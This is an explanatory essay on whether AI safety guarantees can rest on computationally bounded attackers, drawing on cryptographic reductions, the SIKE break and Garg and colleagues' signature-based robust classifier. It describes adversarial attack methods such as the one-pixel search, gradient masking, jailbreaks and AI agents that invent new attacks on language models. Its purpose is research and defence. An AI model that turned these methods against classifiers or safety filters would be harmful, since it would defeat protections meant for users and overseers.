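# Computationally bounded attackers as a basis for AI safety guarantees

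## What it means to guarantee safety against a limited attacker

A safety guarantee for an AI system rules out some kind of failure even when somebody is trying to cause it. An unconditional, or information-theoretic, guarantee holds against every attacker who keeps to the stated rules, whatever their computing power. A computational guarantee holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and only if some mathematical problem is as hard as people believe. Cryptography depends on computational guarantees. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a long message encrypted with a short key can have no other kind. Researchers disagree about whether AI safety can also rely on computational guarantees.

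For example, consider a neural network that takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and returns one of ten labels, such as "frog" or "truck". The question is whether an attacker who is allowed to change a few of the pixels to any colour can force a wrong label.

Changing one pixel is often enough to make a network mislabel a photograph. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, and succeeded on 23, 35 and 31 per cent of images. Their search starts from 400 random candidates, each a pixel position and a colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it mixes old candidates to make 400 new ones and keeps the better of each parent and child. The attacker needs only the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and no knowledge of its internals.

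### What the attacker may see, change and compute

A *threat model* states what the attacker can see, change and compute, and what counts as a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. In the example, success might mean forcing any wrong label or forcing a particular one, which is harder. The attacker might have all the network's weights (white-box access) or see only its answers (black-box access). The paper advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying.

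When people describe an attacker, computing power is the easiest part to leave out, but a computational guarantee has no meaning unless they specify it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and permitted changes.

The *perturbation budget* is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a stated distance. When the attacker repaints pixels, the natural distance is the number of pixels that differ between the two images, called the ℓ0 distance and written $\|x'-x\|_0$. Much of the literature instead uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget on this distance lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only slightly. An *adversarial example* is an input changed within the budget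 so that the model gets it wrong.

No budget quite matches what people care about. *Lecture 18* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign. Stickers or a change of light easily exceed any plausible budget, yet the sign still means "stop". Without a limit, the attacker could repaint it as a yield sign, and no classifier could do better than chance. One way around this is *abstention*, which lets a model refuse to answer when it flags an input as suspicious. The attacker may then submit any input, but succeeds only if the model gives a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

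An "unconditional" guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds. It holds however much computing power the attacker has, but only for certain changes to the input. If a guarantee covers changes to three pixels, someone who fools the classifier with a sticker has not broken it, though they may well have shown that it was of little use.

### Whether an attack exists and whether anyone will find it

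If the one-pixel search fails on a photograph, the photograph may be safe, or the search may have missed a change that works. The image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion one-pixel variants. One run of the 2017 attack tries at most about 40,000 of them. Random testing is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a failure.

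A *certificate* is a checkable statement that no attack within a stated limit changes the model's output on a given input. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) tested a small network on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, of which it labelled 70 correctly. An exact verifier, which determines whether any permitted change alters the label, proved 61 of the 70 safe against every one-pixel change. For the other nine, some one-pixel change forces a wrong label. A faster verifier that relies on approximation certified none of the 61. Failing to certify an input therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, just as failing to find an attack doesn't show that the input is safe.

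The computation needed for a certificate also grows quickly with the number of pixels an attacker may change. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, there are 16 billion possible sets of four pixels and 320 trillion sets of six. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, avoid checking these sets one at a time. If a network tolerates any change to a large group of pixels, it also tolerates any change to a smaller set within that group, so they check large groups chosen to include every smaller set. This method certified some images against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes. The proof applies only to those images and not to new ones, which Carlini and colleagues regard as a key weakness of such proofs.

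Two different claims are in play here, and it helps to write them down. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x,y)$ a randomly drawn image with its correct label, and $B_k(x)$ the set of all images that differ from $x$ in at most $k$ pixels. The claim that adversarial examples do not exist, or are rare, is a bound on

$$R_{\text{exist}} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is an } x' \in B_k(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

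No attacker appears in that formula. The claim that no attacker of a certain kind will find one needs a class $\mathcal{A}$ of attackers, and it is a bound on

$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[x' = A(x,y) \text{ lies in } B_k(x) \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

The symbol "sup" means the largest success chance over all attackers in the class. Garg and colleagues define this quantity using a formal game between an attacker and a challenger. In their version, the model may abstain. The attacker loses if the model refuses an altered image, but refusing an unaltered image still counts as an error.

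An attacker who wins has found an adversarial example, so $R_{\mathcal{A}}$ can never be larger than $R_{\text{exist}}$. The two are equal if the class includes someone who can see the model and has time to try every image in $B_k(x)$. A computational guarantee adds something only where adversarial examples exist but the attackers in the class cannot find them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ask how to train a model that has no adversarial examples, or at least none that an adversary can find easily.

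In practice nobody can usually compute either number, and researchers close in on them from both sides:

$$\text{share broken by a known attack in } \mathcal{A} \;\le\; R_{\mathcal{A}} \;\le\; R_{\text{exist}} \;\le\; \text{share without a certificate}.$$

The 100 CIFAR-10 images show how far apart these quantities can be. The network misclassified 30 of them unaltered, so the attacker succeeds on those without changing anything. Nine more have a one-pixel adversarial example, which makes $R_{\text{exist}}$ 39 per cent on this sample. If the best attacker in some class could find only five of those nine, $R_{\mathcal{A}}$ would be 35 per cent. Someone with only the fast verifier, which produced no certificates, could not have ruled out 100 per cent.

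The claim that no efficient attacker succeeds makes sense only as an average over freshly drawn images, for which the attacker could not have stored the answer. If a fixed photograph has an adversarial example, a trivial program can attack it successfully by printing that example, even if nobody knows which program that is. The claim that no adversarial example exists, by contrast, can be true of a single photograph.

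### A ladder of attackers

The value of a bound on $R_{\mathcal{A}}$ depends on which attackers $\mathcal{A}$ includes. Six classes matter most, ordered here roughly from the fewest attacker options to the most.

- A *first-order attacker* searches using only the model's outputs and gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel value moves. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps that raise the error and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the budget. Mądry and colleagues, working with the ℓ∞ distance, restarted it 100,000 times around single images and never reached a markedly higher error. They conjectured that no other first-order attacker would do much better.
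- A *query-limited attacker* may submit a fixed number of inputs and see the answers, sometimes only the winning label. The one-pixel attack fits here, with a limit of about 40,000 queries for each run.
- A *polynomial-time attacker* may run any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers usually work with this class. It includes methods that nobody has thought of yet, so testing cannot establish a bound against it. That takes a reduction, a proof that any successful attack would also solve a problem believed hard.
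- A *person with unlimited tries* fits no formula. Such a person can read up on the defence, drop an approach that is not working, write new code and come back the next day.
- A *capable AI that can invent new attack methods* has the same freedom and does not get tired. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a library of published attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones. With no human in the loop, they wrote algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing methods.
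- A *computationally unbounded attacker* can try everything within the budget. With two repainted pixels in the running example, that already means about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ images. Only a bound on $R_{\text{exist}}$ is sure to hold here.

These classes are not strictly ordered, and safety against one does not always carry over to the classes listed before it. The clearest case is gradient masking, in which some defences flatten or scramble gradients so that a first-order search fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. A query-limited attacker, who does not use gradients, may then succeed with less information. Carlini and colleagues treat that pattern as strong evidence that a defence has hidden its weak points rather than removed them. Such evaluation mistakes are common. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences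 that later analysis found ineffective.

Whether people or automated search make the stronger attacker also depends on the kind of system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple gradient methods break defences on image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. The opposite has mostly been true of language models, where the counterpart of the adversarial example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers meant it to refuse. Skilled people have routinely found jailbreaks where the automated methods of the time failed. Language also makes the attacker's budget harder to state. One can count the words replaced in a given sentence, but a jailbreak is written from scratch, so there is no original text to compare it with.

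The polynomial-time class is an awkward middle case for a different reason. As far as anyone knows, a person or an AI cannot do more than a feasible amount of computing, so on paper both belong to it. But the definition limits only how running time grows with input size, and sets no limit in hours or dollars for an image of one fixed size. An attack that takes a day and one that would take too long for the attacker to finish can both run in polynomial time. Nasr and colleagues accept defences whose security depends on computation beyond the reach of current technology, but not ones that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

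Only the attacker with unbounded computing power has a fixed place in the ranking. It is at least as strong as any other attacker with the same access and budget, but computing power does not make up for missing access. An unbounded attacker limited to ten queries may fail where an attacker with modest computing power and the model's weights succeeds.

### Four positions

Researchers draw four different conclusions from this. Some, including Garg and colleagues, hope to follow cryptography and prove that any efficient attack on an AI system would solve a problem believed to be hard. Others want certificates that cover every attacker within the budget, regardless of its computing power. A third group, building on the first-order attacker of Mądry and colleagues, aims to defend against the attacks that people can run in practice. A fourth argues that limits on computing hurt the defender more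 than the attacker, since a robust model may be too hard to learn and a filter that uses little compute may miss a harmful request that the more compute-intensive model behind it can decode.

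## How cryptography turns an assumed hard problem into a guarantee

Cryptographers usually argue that a scheme is secure by giving a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that people have tried and failed to solve for years, such as factoring a very large number. Researchers who want guarantees of this kind for AI systems would have to adopt the whole method, including weaknesses such as its reliance on the unproven assumption that the problem is hard.

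### Why cryptographers accept computational security

The one-time pad is a cipher that doesn't depend on a hard problem. Two people share a random key as long as the message, and the sender adds the key to the message bit by bit (equal bits give 0, unequal bits give 1). Every message of that length could have produced the ciphertext under some key, and all the keys are equally likely, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length. But to send a gigabyte, they must first share a gigabyte of secret random bits, which they can never use again.

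In practice, people want to send gigabytes encrypted with a 128-bit key. There are only $2^{128}$ keys, so an unbounded attacker can try each one and keep the result that makes sense. The ciphertext contains enough information to determine the message, and only the amount of computation the search requires protects it. At a billion billion keys a second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

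*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) lists only a few other tasks that can be done securely against an attacker with unlimited computing power, such as authenticating a single message with a one-time key. Almost everything else in cryptography requires some computation to be hard, and given the state of complexity theory, cryptographers have to assume this rather than prove it. The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) gives the example of cubing a number and keeping the remainder after division by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Anyone can compute this function, but nobody knows a fast way to invert it without the primes.

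### The game

Before proving anything, cryptographers define what a break is. The definition usually takes the form of a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly. For encryption, the simplest version goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a random secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext.
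4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is the probability of a right guess minus one half. The game deliberately makes the attacker's task easy, because someone who cannot tell apart encryptions of two messages they chose will not learn a stranger's bank balance from its encryption either. Stronger versions also let the attacker request encryptions or decryptions of other messages before guessing.

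No scheme with a short key can keep every attacker's advantage at exactly zero, because an attacker might guess the key. The definition therefore has to limit both the attacker's time and the chance of success. Naor states an assumption using three numbers, so that for instances of size $n$, no attacker running for time $t$ succeeds with probability better than $\varepsilon$. The size $n$ is the *security parameter*, often the length of the key. Adding one bit to the key adds almost no work for users but doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key.

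Many theorems give no values for $t$ and $\varepsilon$ and describe only how they change as $n$ grows. In this asymptotic style, a scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in $n$ has a *negligible* advantage. A quantity is negligible if, for every fixed power $c$, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. This definition is convenient because a negligible chance of success stays negligible when the attacker tries polynomially many times.

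### A reduction, step by step

One kind of cipher imitates the one-time pad. A *pseudorandom generator* $G$ stretches a short random key $k$ into a string as long as the message, and the sender adds this string to the message as if it were the pad. The sender uses each key for only one message. We assume that no efficient test can tell the generator's output from truly random bits.

Suppose that an attacker $A$ wins the encryption game with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. One can use $A$ to build a test $D$ that breaks the generator. $D$ receives a string $r$, which is either an output of $G$ or truly random, and has to determine which. $D$ acts as the challenger. It runs $A$, takes the two messages that $A$ chooses, tosses a coin to pick one, adds $r$ to it and gives the result to $A$. If $A$ guesses correctly, $D$ answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

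If $r$ came from the generator, $A$ is playing exactly the encryption game and guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. If $r$ is truly random, $A$ is looking at a one-time pad, which carries no information about the coin, and guesses correctly exactly half the time. Hence

$$\Pr[D \text{ answers "generator"} \mid r=G(k)]-\Pr[D \text{ answers "generator"} \mid r \text{ random}]=\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)-\tfrac12=\varepsilon.$$

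$D$ takes only slightly longer to run than $A$. So if no test with about that running time has an advantage above $2^{-80}$ against the generator, no attacker with $A$'s running time has an advantage above $2^{-80}$ against the cipher.

$D$ runs $A$ as a subroutine without relying on how it works, so the proof also covers methods of attack that nobody has invented. Proofs like this let cryptographers concentrate on a few hard problems and base many schemes on them, instead of asking whether each new cipher is safe. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe how one-way functions, if they exist, can be used to build pseudorandom generators. These generators can be used to build functions that look random to anyone who queries them, and those functions can be used for encryption and message authentication.

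### What a reduction loses

The cipher's reduction is unusually clean. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, calls a reduction *tight* when the solver it yields takes hardly longer than the attacker and succeeds almost as often. Many reductions are loose. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, measure the looseness as follows. If an attacker who takes time $T$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ yields a solver that takes time $T'$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon'$, the tightness gap is

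$$\frac{T'\,\varepsilon}{T\,\varepsilon'}.$$

A standard signature scheme shows where such a gap comes from. The signer hashes the message to a random-looking number, then inverts a function $f$ that only the signer can invert. Anyone can check the signature by applying $f$. The attacker may collect signatures on messages of their choice and must then forge one on a new message. A reduction has to supply those signatures without being able to invert $f$, so it fixes the hash values in advance in a way that lets it sign some messages but not others. A forgery is useful only if it is on a message the reduction cannot sign. With $q$ signing queries, the reduction succeeds in roughly one of every $q$ runs. When $f$ is the RSA function, a forger who needs time $t$ therefore yields an inverter that needs time of about $tq$.

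Suppose the attacker can collect $2^{30}$ signatures, about a billion, and the designer wants forgery to take $2^{128}$ steps. The underlying problem must then take about $2^{158}$ steps, since

$$t\cdot 2^{30}\ge 2^{158}\quad\text{gives}\quad t\ge 2^{128}.$$

A designer who picks a 128-bit problem anyway is guaranteed only 98 bits of security. An attack taking about 2^98 operations may not exist, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

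Asymptotic statements hide all of this because they ignore polynomial factors such as $q$. *Concrete security* states the bound in actual operations and queries, and the difference can be large. For one well-known generator, an asymptotic theorem permits taking roughly $\log\log n$ bits from each step, which people took to mean nine bits for a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put those sizes into one of the best concrete bounds and found that it applied only to attackers with a negative running time, so it covered no attackers at all. They also report a gap of $2^{504}$, at realistic sizes, in a theorem often cited in support of lattice-based encryption, a leading candidate to withstand quantum computers.

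Some gaps are artefacts of the proof, and others reflect real weaknesses. For several encryption schemes, extending the single-user security proof to $n$ users loses a factor of $n$, and some attacks really are $n$ times faster against the whole group. In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain that leading researchers often fail to take large gaps seriously, even in protocols of practical importance.

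### Proofs and arguments

The limit on computing power can apply to someone making a claim as well as to someone attacking a secret. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, for instance that a long computation gave a certain result, and the verifier checks by asking random questions. The system is sound if a false statement almost always fails the check. Cryptographers call the system a *proof* if it is sound against every prover, however powerful, and an *argument* if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

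Many arguments begin with the prover sending a short hash of the full record of the computation. The verifier then asks to see a few random entries and checks them against the hash. There are far more possible records than hashes, so many records share the same hash. An unbounded prover could find several records that match the hash it sent and answer each question from whichever one suited. If finding two records with the same hash is hard, a bounded prover has to stick to the record it started with.

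This lets the verifier read very little, but it also means that convincing arguments for false statements exist, and the verifier relies on nobody finding one. Similarly, a classifier with a computational guarantee still has adversarial examples, and the guarantee relies on nobody finding them.

### Which assumptions deserve trust

A reduction justifies only as much confidence in a scheme as people already have in the hard problem. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, hold that security proofs are only as good as their assumptions. In the worst case, the argument is circular because the assumption is the security claim itself. Naor imagines a designer who presents a new signature scheme and assumes that producing a new signature is hard even after seeing many others.

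Naor's remedy is to ask how somebody could show that an assumption is false. The best assumptions allow a public challenge. Anyone can generate a small random puzzle and quickly check a proposed solution, and if the assumption is false, somebody can solve the puzzle. Factoring allows such a challenge, since checking an answer takes one multiplication and a test that the factors are prime. The assumption behind RSA encryption is a little worse, because the only known challenges must be larger to rule out smaller success probabilities. Some assumptions have no knownform of challenge, such as the assumption that anybody who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent that links them. To refute it, a critic would have to exhibit a program that outputs such pairs and then show that no other program could output the exponent as well.

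An assumption that can be refuted earns trust only if people try to refute it, and they have more reason to try when many schemes share it. Koblitz and Menezes point out that an analyst who breaks an assumption made up for a single scheme may gain little, because the designers can produce a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Their list of assumptions that later failed is full of such special-purpose problems. In one case, the key could be recovered in a few seconds with parameters meant to give 128 bits of security. Four variants of an assumption about multilinear maps, a tool that had prompted many new constructions, all proved false.

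Better algorithms have made even the respected problems easier to solve. Costello recalls in *The Case for SIKE* that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman based public-key cryptography on the discrete logarithm problem in 1976, and that within three years a better algorithm would have broken their initial parameters. Factoring algorithms also improved greatly in the decade after RSA appeared. In both cases, larger numbers restored the security margin. A hardness assumption can survive gradual improvements like these, but not an algorithm so good that no practical size of number helps.

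### SIKE

This happened in 2022 to SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key that was meant to resist quantum computers. SIKE was based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced in 2011. Each party takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the curve where it ends. Recovering the path seemed to take exponential time. The protocol also requires each party to publish where the secret path sends certain points.

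Costello, a member of the SIKE team who admitted to a strong partisan bias, made the case for SIKE in 2021. He argued that few new problems in public-key cryptography keep their claimed difficulty for a decade, and that the one behind SIKE had. The designers had even made their parameters smaller, because analysts found that the known attacks needed more computation than first thought. There were also cash prizes for breaking reduced versions. Costello also quotes the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein as saying that SIKE "scares me for being too new".

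On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the US standards agency NIST's competition to choose quantum-resistant schemes. By 30 July a post on NIST's discussion forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), was relaying news of a break that took about an hour on a single processor core. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) cut the time to ten minutes for the weakest of the four parameter sets, and broke the strongest in three and a quarter hours. By Costello's estimates, moving from the weakest set to the strongest should have multiplied the attacker's work by about $2^{118}$, but it multiplied it by only about twenty.

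The attack used the extra points, together with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIDH existed. It does not apply to related schemes that publish no such points, such as CSIDH and SQISign. The attack broke a special version of the isogeny problem in which the attacker gets additional information, and the general problem remains unbroken. A decade without progress had shown only that the people working on SIDH did not know how to use Kani's theorem. That is weaker evidence of security than it seemed, and such evidence is weaker still now that AI systems have joined the search for attacks. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes a similar attack that a second team found independently.

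No reduction could have protected SIKE, because the problem it relied on was easy. The damage was limited because SIKE was still a candidate for standardization and NIST had others.

### The quarrel over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the trouble goes well beyond bad assumptions. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. The Journal of Cryptology's *Editor's Note* (2007) reported that some cryptographers thought the paper unsuitable for the journal.

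Their later survey is mostly a collection of cases that are hard to dismiss. Bluetooth devices pair by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, and the owner then checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke every implementation. In the proof, the six digits depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol they depended only on the first. An attacker could set the second coordinate to zero without changing the digits, and in a quarter of attempts both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

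Other proofs were wrong. The proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, an encryption method with a security proof published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks broke it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame much of this on conference deadlines and on reviewers not being expected to read the appendix containing the proof.

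A subtler case concerns HMAC, a common method of authenticating messages. A 2006 proof used an algorithm with a particular pair of messages written into it. Such a pair exists, but nobody knows how to find it. The proof is mathematically legitimate, but its hardness assumption must also hold against algorithms with this kind of unknown information built in, which are much stronger. Koblitz and Menezes allowed for this and found that a guarantee supposed to cover $2^{60}$ queries with the hash function SHA-1 covered at most $2^{30}$.

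Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the claims were "utterly wrong" and rested on philosophical errors. Goldwasser and Kalai argue that without proofs, cryptographic schemes offer no guarantees and no basis for comparison. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls an early protocol for playing poker at a distance that was designed without a proof. It let one player learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, enough to win in the long run. Lipton found the leak, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then designed a protocol that avoided it, using methods that allowed a proof.

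Barthe describes a more practical answer to faulty proofs, which is to have a computer check them. Researchers have used proof assistants to verify security proofs for OAEP and HMAC, and for OAEP the verification goes down to machine instructions. This deals with errors of logic but does less about errors in the model, such as the one that affected TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one of its modes, even though an automated analysis and handwritten proofs had both covered that mode.

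The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, and nobody on the other side denies that the theorems are conditional. The cases Koblitz and Menezes cite support reading theorems narrowly more than they support doing without them. In the Bluetooth case, for example, comparing the proof line by line with the real protocol would have exposed the hole.

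### A checklist

Koblitz and Menezes divide provable security into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and a proof, and they add an honest interpretation of the result. With the lessons of the broken schemes included, anyone offered a guarantee against bounded attackers, whether for a cipher or for an AI system, can ask for the following:

1. A description of the system that people actually run, including the checks it makes on its inputs.
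2. A game that fixes what the attacker can see, request and compute, and what counts as a win, with all users counted together.
3. A hard problem that is simple, public and distinct from the claim that the system is secure. There should be a challenge that could refute it, other schemes should depend on it, and capable people should have spent years attacking it.
4. A reduction from breaking the system to solving that problem, which outsiders or a proof checker have gone through.
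5. The loss in that reduction as a number, at the sizes in use and for a realistic count of queries.
6. A dial like key length, which the defender can turn up cheaply while the attacker's costs multiply.
7. A public claim no broader than the theorem.
8. A replacement that is ready if the hard problem turns out to be easy.

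## The case for building AI guarantees on hard problems

Cryptographers have wanted to apply their method to machine learning since at least 2018, when Goldwasser called safe machine learning cryptography's next frontier in *Cryptography & Machine Learning*. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan now teach a course at MIT that applies the same steps, from the attack game to the reduction, to machine learning. Either a system built this way is secure or somebody has solved a hard problem. The cryptographer Silvio Micali said of these outcomes, "Either way, science wins", but in the second case people relying on the system lose their guarantee of security.

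The main evidence that the method can work for classifiers comes from Garg and colleagues, who proved that for some tasks, limiting the attacker's computing power makes a classifier much safer.

### Why limit the attacker at all

An unconditional guarantee may be impossible for the systems people care about. Garg and colleagues cite proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some simple kinds of input, such as vectors of independent Gaussian noise. If a classifier makes a noticeable number of mistakes on such inputs in high dimensions, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong. Nobody knows whether photographs or speech behave this way, because nobody can describe their distributions precisely. If they do, demanding that no adversarial examples exist is like demanding perfect secrecy from a short key. Cryptographers stopped demanding perfect secrecy long ago and still have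 good encryption.

The attacker also has a large space to search, since there are about $10^{85}$ ways to flip 50 bits in a string of 1,000. A space this large can make the search hard but doesn't guarantee it, because gradients or some other structure may lead straight to a solution.

Existing certificates don't take into account how hard a model is to attack. Garg and colleagues suggest that certificates designed for computationally bounded attackers could prove more about existing models, such as those of Mądry and colleagues, which seemed to resist the attacks of the time.

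### The attack game

Garg and colleagues define robustness with a game, as cryptographers define the security of encryption. Inputs are bit strings, and $d(x,x')$ is the number of bits in which $x$ and $x'$ differ. The classifier either outputs a label or abstains by outputting $\star$.

1. The challenger draws training examples and uses them to train a classifier $h$.
2. The challenger draws a fresh input $x$ with its correct label $y$ and gives both to the attacker.
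3. The attacker, who may query $h$ and draw more examples, returns an input $x'$.

An attacker who returns $x$ unchanged wins if $h(x)\neq y$. An attacker who changes the input wins if

$$d(x,x')\le b,\qquad h(x')\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x')\neq\star,$$

where $b$ is the perturbation budget. If abstaining on an unchanged input did not count as an error, a classifier that always abstained would be perfectly robust.

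The definition compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original $x$. Some researchers instead compare it with the true label of $x'$, which is equivalent if no change within the budget alters the true label.

Let $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(h)$ be the best winning probability of any attacker with budget $b$ who is limited to circuits of size $s$. (A circuit is a program for inputs of one fixed length, and its size is roughly the number of steps it takes.) A family of classifiers $h_n$, one for each security parameter $n$, has *computational risk* at most $R$ if for every polynomial $s(n)$

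$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s(n)}(h_n)\le R(n)+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a negligible quantity. Like other asymptotic definitions, this one promises nothing at any particular size, but Garg and colleagues note that one can instead fix $n$ and $s$ and drop the negligible term, which gives a concrete security bound.

A claim about computational risk also passes Naor's test for a good assumption if the challenger can train the classifier and draw examples efficiently. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can try to refute it by playing the game in public and winning more often than $R(n)$ allows.

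### Signing the input

Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any classifier $h$ that has a low error rate $\alpha$ on ordinary inputs but is easy to fool. They change the task and leave $h$ as it is.

In the first attempt, whoever supplies the inputs holds a secret signing key and attaches a signature to each one. The new classifier checks the signature with the matching public verification key. It abstains if the check fails and otherwise returns $h(x)$. An attacker can alter the signature alone, but then $h$ still receives the original $x$ and gives the same answer. An attacker who alters $x$ needs a valid signature on the altered version, and signature schemes are designed to prevent anyone from producing one without the signing key.

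This version doesn't fit the usual definition of a learning task. The learner would need the verification key as well as the examples, and if extra information were allowed, the learner could simply be given a robust classifier. Also, only the holder of the signing key could generate examples. Garg and colleagues solve both problems by creating a new key pair for each example and including the verification key in the input.

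But now the attacker can replace the verification key with one whose signing key they know. To prevent this, the input contains the verification key in an error-correcting code, a longer string from which a decoder recovers the key even after a certain number of bits have flipped. An input then has three parts, the original $x$, a signature $\sigma$ and the encoded key $c$, and the classifier is

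$$h_n(x,\sigma,c)=\begin{cases}h(x)&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature on }x\text{ under the key decoded from }c,\\ \star&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $e$ be the number of flips that the code can correct and $\ell$ the length of the signature. Garg and colleagues prove two bounds. For attackers limited to polynomial size $s$,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{e,s}(h_n)\le\alpha+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

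and for attackers with unlimited computing power,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b+\ell}(h_n)\ge\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h).$$

The first bound follows from a reduction. Suppose an attacker wins with at most $e$ flips. The decoder still recovers the original key, because so few flips cannot affect it. If the attacker did not change $x$, then $h$ was already wrong about $x$, which happens with probability $\alpha$. If the attacker changed $x$, the classifier gave an answer only because the new signature was valid, so the attacker has signed a message that the key's owner never signed. A forger can therefore run the attacker once and output the signature it produces. This reduction is almost tight, unlike many of those that Koblitz and Menezes criticise. It also works if the attacker can read the classifier's code, because the classifier contains no secrets.

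The second bound holds because an unbounded attacker can find an $x'$ that fools $h$, try every possible signature until one is valid for $x'$, and replace the old signature with it. Replacing the signature adds at most $\ell$ flips to the $b$ needed to fool $h$.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of ordinary images, and flipping 50 bits is enough to fool it on 90 per cent of them. Suppose also that each image carries a 512-bit signature and a verification key encoded in 6,000 bits, with a code that corrects up to 600 flips. The attacker can flip any 600 bits of the whole input.

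An unbounded attacker flips at most 562 bits, 50 in the image and up to 512 in the signature, and succeeds on at least 90 per cent of images. About half the bits of the new signature will probably match the old one, so a typical attack needs only about 306 flips. A bounded attacker has the same limit of 600 flips and the same knowledge of how to fool the classifier, but still has to forge a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, and the best known attacks on it with ordinary computers take about $2^{128}$ operations. As long as forgery is infeasible, the bounded attacker succeeds on only about 5 per cent of images, the ones that the classifier already gets wrong.

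An attacker with a larger budget can avoid forging a signature by generating their own pair of keys, signing the altered image and overwriting the encoded key. Two unrelated encoded keys typically differ in about 3,000 of their 6,000 bits, and the decoder corrects up to 600 errors, so 2,400 flips are usually enough to replace the key. Including the changes to the image and signature, the attack takes about 2,700 flips and runs in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

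The guarantee also covers one image at a time. Someone who attacks a billion images needs to forge a signature under only one of a billion keys, which can reduce security by about 30 bits. A designer can compensate by using longer keys.

### Classifiers that must answer, and learners that cannot do better

A car approaching a traffic sign can't always abstain, so Garg and colleagues give a second construction in which the classifier must choose label 0 or label 1. An input with label 1 contains many copies of a valid signature on a message, and an input with label 0 contains many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

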